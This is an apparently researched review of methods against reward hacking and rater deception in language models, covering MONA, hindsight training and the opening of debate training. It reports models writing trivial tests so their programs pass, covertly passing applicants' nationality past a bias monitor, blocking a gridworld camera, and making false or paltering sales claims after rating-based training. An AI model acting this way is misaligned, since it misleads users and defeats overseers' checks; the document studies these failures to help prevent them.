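Experiments with simulated users cannot show whether real people sometimes reward harmful replies, but there is some evidence from elsewhere that they do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants rated sycophantic replies as better and were more likely to return to the model. The replies also made participants surer that they were in the right in a quarrel and less willing to repair the relationship. These are average effects, so a taste for validation may not be confined to a small minority, although siding with someone in a quarrel is much milder than recommending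 methamphetamine.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, and fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had evidently adopted false beliefs, but those in which users had acted on the model's advice against their own values, often with regret, received one much less often.

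This is the best available evidence that models have an opportunity to game user ratings, but it does not measure the size of that opportunity. Vulnerable users do not necessarily give ratings that can be gamed, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

Simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that may make deception look easier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks, including flight bookings. The simulators were too cooperative and gave uniformly more positive ratings. After an error, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. A real customer might well ask an assistant for the booking reference, for example. On an index of resemblance to human users, GPT-4o-mini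 scored 72.1 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for agreement between groups of people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) points out that researchers usually check simulators reply by reply or feature by feature, rather than checking the spread of behaviour across a population, which the argument about a gameable minority depends on.

Whether a policy can recognise gameable users depends on the service. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations may store notes much like those in the experiment, and people in distress often describe their situation at length. It is harder to judge how strongly real feedback would influence a policy, because Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings alone and had a rating for every conversation, whereas OpenAI combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other reward signals. Those other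 signals may not offer much protection. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies using a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the share of disempowering replies changed little.

Booking assistance would be the easiest setting in which to measure directly how often people reward deception. Adult volunteers could try to book tickets through the original and the trained policy while the booking tool fails, rate the replies immediately, and learn the truth afterwards. The share who give a thumbs up to an invented booking would replace the assumption in the rating prompt, and no volunteer would have to receive advice about drugs or violence.

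## Myopic training

In Williams and colleagues' action-advice environment, training added up the ratings from the whole conversation, so a high rating from a user who had enjoyed taking a risk also reinforced the earlier reply that encouraged the risk. Myopic training prevents this by rewarding each action only with the score it gets at that step.

Myopic training alone would also stop a model from learning useful actions whose benefits come later, such as asking a question before giving advice. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an overseer's forecast to the reward. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" because training optimizes one step at a time, while the overseer, who may be a person or a model, considers later effects.

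"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" divides reward hacking into two kinds. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward. In a multi-step hack, the only kind MONA targets, at least two steps of an undesired strategy have to work together, because none of them would produce the high return alone. A step ends when the model receives a reward, or a response from its environment that it could react to.

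### The two objectives

Suppose that at step $i$ a model is in situation $s_i$ and takes action $a_i$. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it towards the action that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the expected reward from every later step up to the last one, $T$, where a $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the second term with a forecast:

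$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The experimenters split each recorded episode into single steps and run the usual training algorithm on these steps.

In a hypothetical example, a policy writes tests for a programming problem, then writes a program and is rewarded when the program passes those tests. An overseer also scores the tests but slightly undervalues thoroughness.

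| | Overseer's score for the tests | Reward for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Trivial tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the sum of the rewards from both steps, so the policy learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.6 for trivial ones, so the policy learns to write thorough tests. It then trains the program-writing step on that step's own reward. If practice raises this reward from 0.5 to 0.7, the MONA policy's total is 1.5, which is still lower than the total with trivial tests, even though its programs are better.

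The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack for MONA to prevent it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to write thorough tests only if the overseer's preference for them exceeds the 0.5 points that trivial tests gain later, whereas under MONA any preference for them is enough. But if the overseer scored both kinds of test equally, MONA would favour neither, and if the overseer preferred the trivial ones, the policy would learn the hack.

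Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about which variables each method gives a model an incentive to influence. They draw a causal diagram with arrows from actions to states, from each state to the next, and from states to rewards. A model has a *control incentive* over a variable if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to something that training maximises for that action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a model acting at step $i$ has a control incentive over every state and reward from step $i$ onward. Under MONA, it has one only over the immediate state $s_i$, the immediate reward $r^I_i$ and the approval $r^A_i$.

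The proof follows directly from the diagram, so it depends on the assumption that no arrow runs from later outcomes to the approval. The approval is still on the list, so a model trained with MONA has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action, whether or not the action is good.

### Test-driven development

The first of the three experiments resembles the invented example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a simple Python problem and then a program. The first reward was a second copy's score for the tests' validity and correctness, and that copy's instructions did not mention coverage. The second reward was the share of the model's own tests that the program passed. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods and changed only whether the second reward also reinforced writing the tests. They kept 500 of the 1,149 problems for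 evaluation and graded the programs on gold tests held out of training.

The experiment used ten random seeds for each method. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher observed reward than MONA but did worse on the gold tests. After about 500 training steps, its policy typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the input unchanged, while the MONA policy's program sorted the list.

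The starting model was already good at such problems, so training had little to improve. The experimenters therefore told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an "incorrect solution", which they believe subtly affected exploration. Much of MONA's improvement may have come from recovering skill that the prompt had suppressed. The contrast in hacking does not seem to depend on the prompt, since they report that it also appears when the prompt is removed, although the MONA policy then learns nothing new.

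A penalty for long programs probably made the hack more attractive. It typically subtracted between 0.2 and 1.0 points, while passing every test earned at most one point, and trivial tests allow very short programs. The penalty was meant to discourage programs that simply list each test input with its expected output, a single-step hack that MONA does not prevent.

Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, who ran the coding experiment, why the MONA policy did not drift into writing trivial tests, which can be perfectly correct. Lindner thinks the main reason is that the grader implicitly favored fuller tests, despite its instructions. The team never tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner defends the grader as a reasonable model of a person who can't evaluate tests well but finds ten identical ones odd. That may be right, but the experiment then demonstrates MONA only where the overseer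 already slightly favors the desired behavior.

### Loan decisions

In the second test, the policy summarised a loan application and then used only the summary to decide whether to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that nationality predicted the correct label every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

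Over five seeds, MONA reached roughly that limit and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, while both almost entirely avoided the monitor's penalty. To test whether nationality was responsible, the experimenters swapped it in each application and left everything else, including the label, unchanged. The ordinary policy's score fell sharply, while the MONA policy's score hardly changed. So the ordinary policy had learned to pass nationality through the summary without alerting the monitor.

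This measurement is more convincing than a model's opinion of whether a summary looks biased, because it shows that nationality caused the decisions. It provides less evidence about how well MONA performs when a task needs foresight. The approval gave no guidance on what makes a summary useful, but the applications were short, and Lindner points out that the policy could repeat all the relevant facts.

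In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary policy still passed nationality on covertly, probably because the model was already reluctant to mention it. The monitor's penalty therefore can't fully explain the concealment.

### The camera gridworld

The third test allows more than two steps. On a four-by-four grid, an agent should push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. The agent can instead block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each box earns 1 point, each move subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves.

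Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon, meaning the number of steps over which training adds up rewards, from one (MONA) to the full episode. They also added varying amounts of random noise to the approval. With a one-step horizon and exact approval, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. Longer horizons led to more hacking. With noisier approval, the one-step agent completed the task less reliably, and good performance required a longer horizon. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

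Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, though it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, and the horizon could safely be longer when more boxes were needed. This does not give developers a rule for choosing a horizon, because outside the laboratory they would not know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

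The exact approval was computed from a policy that was optimal for the *intended* reward, which deducts a point for a second box, so the overseer in effect had the gold label. The sweep is good evidence about the effect of the horizon, but it doesn't show whether a real overseer could supply such approval.

In another run, the experimenters tested whether MONA works only because the agent never finds the hack. They used MONA to train an agent that initially always blocked the camera. It learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

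### Replications and extensions

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for the gridworld. Agents trained with ordinary PPO hacked 91.5% of the time, whereas those trained with MONA never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures come from the original runs, so they are a check on the published contrast, not an independent replication. Heath did rerun the simpler version that uses no neural network.

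Heath's extension replaced the exact approval with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval was the difference between the estimates. The best of these agents never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking here is almost no evidence that learned approval is safe.

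The two language-model tests appear to have no published replication, and an exact one would be difficult because the training code for Gemini is proprietary. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a fourth environment, omitted from the main results, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion, but the agents tried various ways of colluding and never settled on one, so there was no stable hack for MONA to prevent.

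### Approval based on outcomes

The theorem assumes that the approval does not depend on what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption on the loan task by changing only the source of approval. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Training was still myopic because the policy gained nothing from its own later decisions.

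Multi-step hacking returned as the policy learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model, so the decisions changed when the experimenters swapped nationalities. A one-step horizon therefore offers little protection if approval depends on the outcome. This finding also puts MONA at odds with hindsight training, which deliberately shows raters the consequences of an answer.

Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. In the safest version the paper describes, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This rules out good plans that the overseer could not carry out. In the main experiments, the overseer instead predicted how useful an action would be when the model continued the task, without seeing what the model did next.

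Some of the risk returns if a better predictor makes the forecast instead of the overseer. For example, traders in a prediction market might correctly forecast a high reward for a summary because they notice that it reveals nationality. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would earn that reward.

### The performance cost

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals each action's true future value under the best possible policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future value under the expert's policy. But they measure performance by the specified reward and assume exact forecasts, which real overseers cannot make.

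With a real overseer, the policy won't learn a good action whose value the overseer fails to see. Their example is "Move 37", an unexpected move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is less damaging than it looks, because commentators found the move strange but did not dismiss it. He suggests training a Go program on approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. This would be a good test of how much performance is lost, since a Go program's strength is easy to measure.

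In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA for the systems of the time, whose reward hacks people could still detect and patch. They proposed it for later systems whose hacks people might miss.

### Can a myopically trained model still plan?

Myopic training limits which consequences reinforce an action, but it does not stop a model from thinking about the future. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this objection in 2020, before MONA existed. Part of it is mathematical. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, define the reward

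$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning on $R$ has the same best policy as myopic training on $M$. If long-term planning helps a model to score well under one, it also helps under the other. So a short horizon cannot make a model safe by itself, and much depends on how the overseer arrives at $M$.

Filan recounts Ngo's example of a model that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. If the imagined book contains propaganda that persuades the overseer or looks likely to sell, the overseer approves the first paragraph and so rewards a plan to manipulate readers.

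Lindner concedes that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but considers it much less likely that training would find it. The first steps of a multi-step hack usually look odd, and MONA gives the model no later reward to make up for a low score now. Filan replies that the dangerous overseer is one who foresees the good result but not the bad means, since someone who foresees neither will not reward the plan and someone who foresees both will reject it. Lindner finds the dangerous combination implausible in a person who simply imagines what will happen, but accepts that a prediction market could produce it.

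Ngo would reply that if an overseer's forecasts are too vague to be manipulated, they are also too vague to teach a model ambitious plans. This seems to me the strongest part of the objection. Existing experiments don't address it, because none of their tasks required the overseer to approve a long and unfamiliar plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes the middle position that a very capable agent could still exploit approval, but that myopic training leaves much less room for it.

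### What this means for deceiving raters

When a model gives one answer and a rater scores it, there are no later rewards, so the ordinary objective and MONA's objective both reduce to maximising the rater's score. MONA is then the same as ordinary RLHF, which Lindner calls "kind of MONA already". Farquhar and colleagues therefore list sycophancy among the problems that MONA cannot solve.

This excludes most of the existing tests of rater deception.

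| Test | What training rewards | Could MONA reduce deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | One answer with its argument | No |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | One program, scored on tests the policy did not write | No |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy talk and political questions | One reply | No |
| Williams and colleagues, booking assistance | Two replies | Only for tactics that pay off in a later rating |
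| Williams and colleagues, action advice | Two replies | Yes, if the later rating drives the harmful advice |

The longer conversations that Williams and colleagues tried produced little more harm than the short ones, so they leave MONA little to remove.

Action advice is the most promising candidate. Experimenters could train one policy on the sum of the ratings, as before, and a second on each reply's own rating. A third would also receive an overseer's forecast of whether the advice will serve the user. If only the first policy learned to push users towards gambling, the incentive would have come from the later ratings, and myopic training would have removed it. If the second policy also learned to do this, users must have been rewarding the encouragement immediately.

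Such an experiment would also fill a gap in the evidence for MONA, whose three tests did not involve human raters or measure anyone's beliefs.

MONA's effectiveness also depends on what the developer counts as a step. Lindner suggests that a developer might stop an agent after an hour and judge its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. Shorter steps give the agent less room to prepare a deception, but they require more judgements, each made with less knowledge of how the work will turn out. Some deceptions fit into a step of any length. For example, an agent that falsely claims a booking has succeeded gets a thumbs up immediately, so the developer would have to change the rating itself to remove the incentive.

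## Hindsight training

A customer who rated the booking assistant after being turned away at the door would not reward it for inventing a booking. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on such delayed ratings, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A rater consults the model, makes a decision, sees a simulated outcome of that decision and then gives feedback. Because the outcome is simulated, nobody has to wait for a real one or be harmed by it.

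### Foresight value and hindsight value

A user leaves a conversation in some state of mind $z$, which includes beliefs about the world, and then acts in a world whose actual state is $s$. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the utility that the user can expect from acting this way. A rater who scores the conversation immediately doesn't know $s$ and has to rely on belief. Liang and colleagues call the result the foresight value:

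$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

where $b(\cdot \mid z)$ is what the user believes after the conversation. The hindsight value replaces this belief with the estimate $P^W$ of a world model, which simulates outcomes without having seen the conversation:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The state of mind $z$ still matters in the second formula because it determines what the user does.

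Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting a shopper's requirement. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. A chatbot exaggerates, so the shopper becomes 90% sure that the television is suitable and buys it. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If the chatbot is honest, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. Exaggeration therefore earns a higher immediate rating than honesty but a lower hindsight rating.

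The general argument has five premises:

1. The value of advice lies in the results of the decisions it leads to.
2. A rater who has not seen these results has to predict them.
3. The conversation influences the prediction, so a model can raise an immediate rating by creating false hopes.
4. False hopes cannot change the outcome that a simulator produces for a given decision, if the simulator has no access to the conversation.
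5. A rater who sees this outcome scores what happened, rather than what the model promised.

If all five hold, a model can raise its rating only by changing what the user decides, and giving the user false hope raises the rating only when it leads to a better decision. Some lies can still be rewarded, because a false warning that scares a shopper away from a bad purchase gets as high a rating as a true one.

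The fifth premise is the most doubtful. In practice, the rater sees the outcome but also remembers the conversation, so charm or an excuse given in advance may still earn a higher rating. The first premise suits shopping better than, for example, a conversation in which someone wants comfort.

### Three advice tasks

The main task is a shopping chatbot. Each scenario has three products of one type, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. A product either has a feature, lacks it, or has no information listed for it. The shopper has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sees at most the prices. The chatbot sees all the information in its prompt, so it can always answer honestly, even if the honest answer is that the resolution is not specified. The other two tasks replace the products with restaurants and online courses.

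Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the policies, plays the shopper. It talks to the chatbot, reasons about its options and picks one of the three products or none. It then compares the service of two shops and states which it prefers. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such preferences for each policy and task, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. Another 1,200 scenarios formed the test set.

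The three feedback conditions differ in what the shopper knows when stating the preference. Under immediate feedback, the shopper knows only the conversation. Under partial hindsight, the shopper also learns something about the outcome, such as whether the purchased television has 8K resolution. Under oracle hindsight, the shopper learns all the facts.

The true utility of a purchase comes from the product data, so it does not depend on anyone's satisfaction. Suppose the shopper needs 8K resolution and two TVs have it, one for $600 and one for $900.

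| Shopper's choice | True utility |
|---|---|
| The $600 set with 8K | 1 |
| The $900 set with 8K | 600 / 900 ≈ 0.67 |
| A set without 8K | −1 |
| No purchase | 0 |

On this scale, missing a good purchase lowers the score by up to one point, while making an unsuitable purchase instead lowers it by up to two.

### Results with simulated shoppers

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. With hindsight, both rose. The first version of the paper, *RLHS* (2025), has the complete final figures for Llama-2-7B on the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

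| Algorithm and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO, oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| DPO, oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

True utility is the safest column to compare because it does not depend on when the shopper gives the rating. Under PPO, partial hindsight raised it by 0.89 points, from −0.71 to 0.18, which is a large effect. But a shopper who ignored the chatbot and never bought anything would score 0, so 0.71 points of the gain are equivalent to no longer causing bad purchases. The final utility of 0.18 is only modestly better than having no adviser.

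The restaurant and course tasks, which used Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight feedback raised true utility substantially.

### The study with people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people from Prolific to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Both were trained with DPO, one using immediate feedback and the other using partial hindsight. Each of ten scenarios had 20 participants, ten per model. Participants received a requirement, consulted the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

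| | Immediate-feedback model | Hindsight model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they learned the outcome, participants were about equally satisfied with the hindsight model and the immediate-feedback model, although the immediate-feedback model gave much worse advice. Their ratings of the hindsight model correlated with true utility, but their ratings of the immediate-feedback model showed no significant correlation. The immediate-feedback model made false statements in eight of the ten scenarios and the hindsight model in none.

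Participants could only ask the chatbot about the required feature, ask about the price, or say they were ready to decide, and its replies had been generated in advance. They could not ask if it was sure or request the full specifications. A real shopper who pressed it might have uncovered some of the false claims or been told more of them. Participants were also assigned their requirements and had none of their own money at stake, so their regret was largely hypothetical.

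The script also means that the 200 results may not be independent, because participants in the same scenario chose among the same products with the help of the same prepared replies. If the results are independent, the difference in true utility, 0.59, is about 5.6 standard errors, which matches the published p-value of $4 \times 10^{-8}$. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the difference would be only about 2.4 standard errors. The effect is probably real, but ten scenarios are too few to estimate its size very precisely.

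In this study, people tested the finished models but did not supply the training feedback. To check the simulated shopper, Llama-3.1-70B, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten, and the model's purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in twenty.

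### Transfer to other tests

A model that learns honesty while selling televisions might become more honest elsewhere. Liang and colleagues tested models trained only on the shopping task on three public benchmarks. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, HaluEval asks whether a given response contains invented information, and TrustLLM covers several aspects of trustworthiness. On TruthfulQA, the hindsight model was more accurate than the immediate-feedback model. The results for Llama-3-8B on HaluEval and on a TrustLLM test of privacy judgements were:

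| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering (accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries (accuracy) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, privacy judgements (correlation) | 0.615 | 0.603 | 0.664 |

On question answering and summaries, hindsight training did better than training on immediate feedback mainly because immediate feedback made the model worse. Hindsight training improved on the original model by only one or two points. On dialogue and privacy, more of the difference comes from hindsight training improving the model. None of these tests involves a rater whose approval the model could win, so they are evidence about general truthfulness, not about whether the model would mislead people in a new task.

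### What the model still knew

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later examined more closely how immediate feedback had changed these models. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth. They created three versions of the cheapest product in each of the 1,200 test scenarios, with the requested feature present, absent or unspecified. Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it was absent and 20.9% of cases where it was unspecified. After training, these figures rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

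They also estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the model's belief $p$ that a statement is true and its explicit claim $y$. An index near 1 means that the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. A consistent liar scores near 0, as does a consistently honest model, because their claims both depend closely on what they believe. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it". This is better evidence of a loss of honesty than the QuALITY results, where the policy often lacked the text it needed to find the right answer.

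The most harmful tactic after training was paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. In a regression on the shopping data, paltering lowered the buyer's true utility by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. Unverified claims lowered it by 0.53 after training. These estimates depend on a model's labels, and people agreed poorly on what counts as each tactic.

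Paltering could be a good test for hindsight training. A fact-checker might find no false sentence to penalise, but a disappointed buyer would still give a low rating. *Machine Bullshit* compares models before and after training on immediate feedback, so it does not show whether hindsight feedback reduces paltering. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) published a version of the original paper in the findings of ACL, a language technology conference, covering the same three advice tasks and three benchmarks.

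### Harm after the simulation ends

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards at each step, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step. The error shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but it can start out very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it can be as large as 6.3 after ten steps, compared with a maximum possible difference of 20. After 50 steps it is at most 0.09. For a more patient user with $\gamma = 0.99$, the same precision takes about 760 steps.

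The length of the simulation matters when the harm from advice appears late. If a simulation covers one year of an investment, training favours recommending funds that do well for that year, including those that collapse in the third. The model then has the same incentive as before to create false hopes, provided they last until the simulation ends. The shopping task does not test this, because the shopper can learn right after buying a product whether it is suitable.

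### Outcomes the user never observes

Liang and colleagues give an example in which partial hindsight failed. A shopper needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, and there was no data on whether option C did. The hindsight model told the shopper that A was the only suitable choice. The shopper bought A, which gave a true utility of 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81, and had no way of learning that B was also suitable and cost $180 less.

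Oracle hindsight would have revealed this, but it raised average utility only slightly over partial hindsight. Liang and colleagues infer that the main problem is how poorly people predict consequences, rather than what they cannot observe. That may be true in their task, where partial hindsight reveals the most important fact about the purchase, but it is less convincing as a general claim. For example, a shopper whom a chatbot talks out of a good purchase may never discover the mistake. In the study with people, non-buyers received no new information before their second rating. The two failures that Lang and colleagues describe remain possible when raters see only part of an outcome.

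Real users can also see an outcome and misread it. Some Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study adopted false beliefs that the model had validated and acted on them by ending relationships, moving home or confronting supposed conspirators. Most kept expressing the belief and voiced no regret. Others sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted them as inauthentic. Users who rated the model later would probably mark it down for the messages but not for the false beliefs, although the beliefs arguably did more damage. A simulated outcome could help only if it also revealed that the belief was false.

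### A faulty simulator

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't need to be accurate, because its errors do not depend on the policy's responses to the user and so the policy has no incentive to distort them. To test this, they replaced Llama-3.1-70B as the simulator with the much weaker Llama-2-7B, the policy's starting model. Under PPO, true utility was 0.12 with the weaker simulator, 0.18 with the larger one, and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

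The argument overlooks one kind of exploit. The policy cannot change the simulator's errors, but it can influence which ones affect its ratings by steering what the user buys. If the simulator treats every unspecified resolution as 8K, the policy earns high ratings by steering users to televisions with unspecified resolution. Random errors would mostly slow learning, but the policy can learn to exploit consistent ones.

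The test with a weaker simulator was also fairly easy. The first version of the paper describes the outcomes as ground truth supplied by the system, while the later version describes them as simulated by Llama-3.1-70B and reports the same results. In either case, the simulator probably had access to the product data, since it could not otherwise determine whether a particular television had 8K resolution. A simulator for medical or financial advice would have to predict facts that nobody has yet recorded. A harder test would give the simulator a known, consistent error and measure how often the policy learns to exploit it.

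### The dispute over foresight and hindsight

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed MONA, disagree with this approach. They discuss hindsight feedback as a remedy for sycophancy, but think that feedback on outcomes invites multi-step hacks. They would instead have raters judge actions by foresight, and would address single-step hacks like sycophancy with other methods, such as AI assistance for raters.

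Farquhar and colleagues also rank six sources of approval roughly by safety. Simulated outcomes come fourth if the overseer completes the task in the simulator and fifth if the AI system does. Hindsight training is closest to the fourth, because a simulated user makes the decision. They object that a model that can nudge whoever completes the task has an incentive to start a hack and nudge that person into finishing it. This objection applies especially to an adviser, whose job is to influence what someone does next.

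The evidence from MONA is the loan experiment, in which approval based on a frozen model's decisions brought hacking back. But the outcome score in that experiment was flawed because it rewarded decisions based on nationality, whereas the score in the shopping task measures what the shopper wants. The two results are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about whether a developer can trust a rater's prediction more than an outcome score. MONA still rewards a model for making a rater expect good results, which is the incentive that hindsight is meant to remove. Liang and colleagues assume that the model does nothing after the conversation that could affect the outcome or the evidence for it.

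An extended shopping task could separate the two views. The assistant would recommend a product and, in some versions, also write the report on its performance that the shopper reads before giving a hindsight rating. The experimenters would also vary whether the shopper can check the recommendation at the time. The two theories lead to these predictions about the recommendation:

| Can the shopper check it at the time? | Who reports the outcome? | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating |
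|---|---|---|---|
| No | An independent simulator | False promises | Honest advice |
| Yes | The assistant | Honest advice | Products whose faults a report can hide |
| No | The assistant | False promises | Products whose faults a report can hide |

The experiments by Liang and colleagues resemble the first row, where hindsight should do better. The second row favours MONA, and both methods fail in the third. Product data would provide gold labels in all three rows. If no hacking appeared in the second row even after long training, the objection to hindsight would be much weaker for tasks of this length. Experimenters could also combine the methods by scoring each recommendation with an independent simulator and withholding any reward that the assistant's own report earns later. This should lead to honest advice in all three rows if the simulator is accurate and the shopper's rating follows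 the outcome.

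## Debate training

Debate training rewards a second model for arguing against the first model's answer, with the aim of revealing flaws while the rater is still deciding. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Hindsight training does not help when the rater never notices the consequences of a bad answer, as may happen with a flawed proof or a one-sided summary.

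### The game and its premise

In the version that most recent experiments use, a solver answers a question, a critic argues against the answer, and a judge reads both and gives a verdict. The critic loses whatever share of the judge's approval the solver wins. One policy usually plays both roles under different prompts, an arrangement known as self-play. If $J(a,c)$ is the judge's approval of answer $a$ after reading critique $c$, ideal play leads to

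$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

Debate training rewards the solver most for the answer that holds up best against the most damaging critique, rather than the one that looks best unchallenged, as in ordinary RLHF.

Suppose a judge working alone approves 70% of a solver's sound solutions and 80% of its convincing but wrong ones. Training on these verdicts favours the convincing but wrong solutions. If the critic's best objections lower these approval rates to 60% and 30%, training favours sound solutions, even though the judge is no better at mathematics.

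The method rests on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. This premise fails if the critic cannot find the flaw in a wrong answer or cannot explain it to the judge. It also fails if a false objection to a right answer does as much damage as a true objection to a wrong one. In the example, the solver would have no reason to prefer sound solutions if invented objections also cut their approval to 30%.

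After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues care only whether that answer is correct and aligned. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts.

### Consultancy and the first trained debaters

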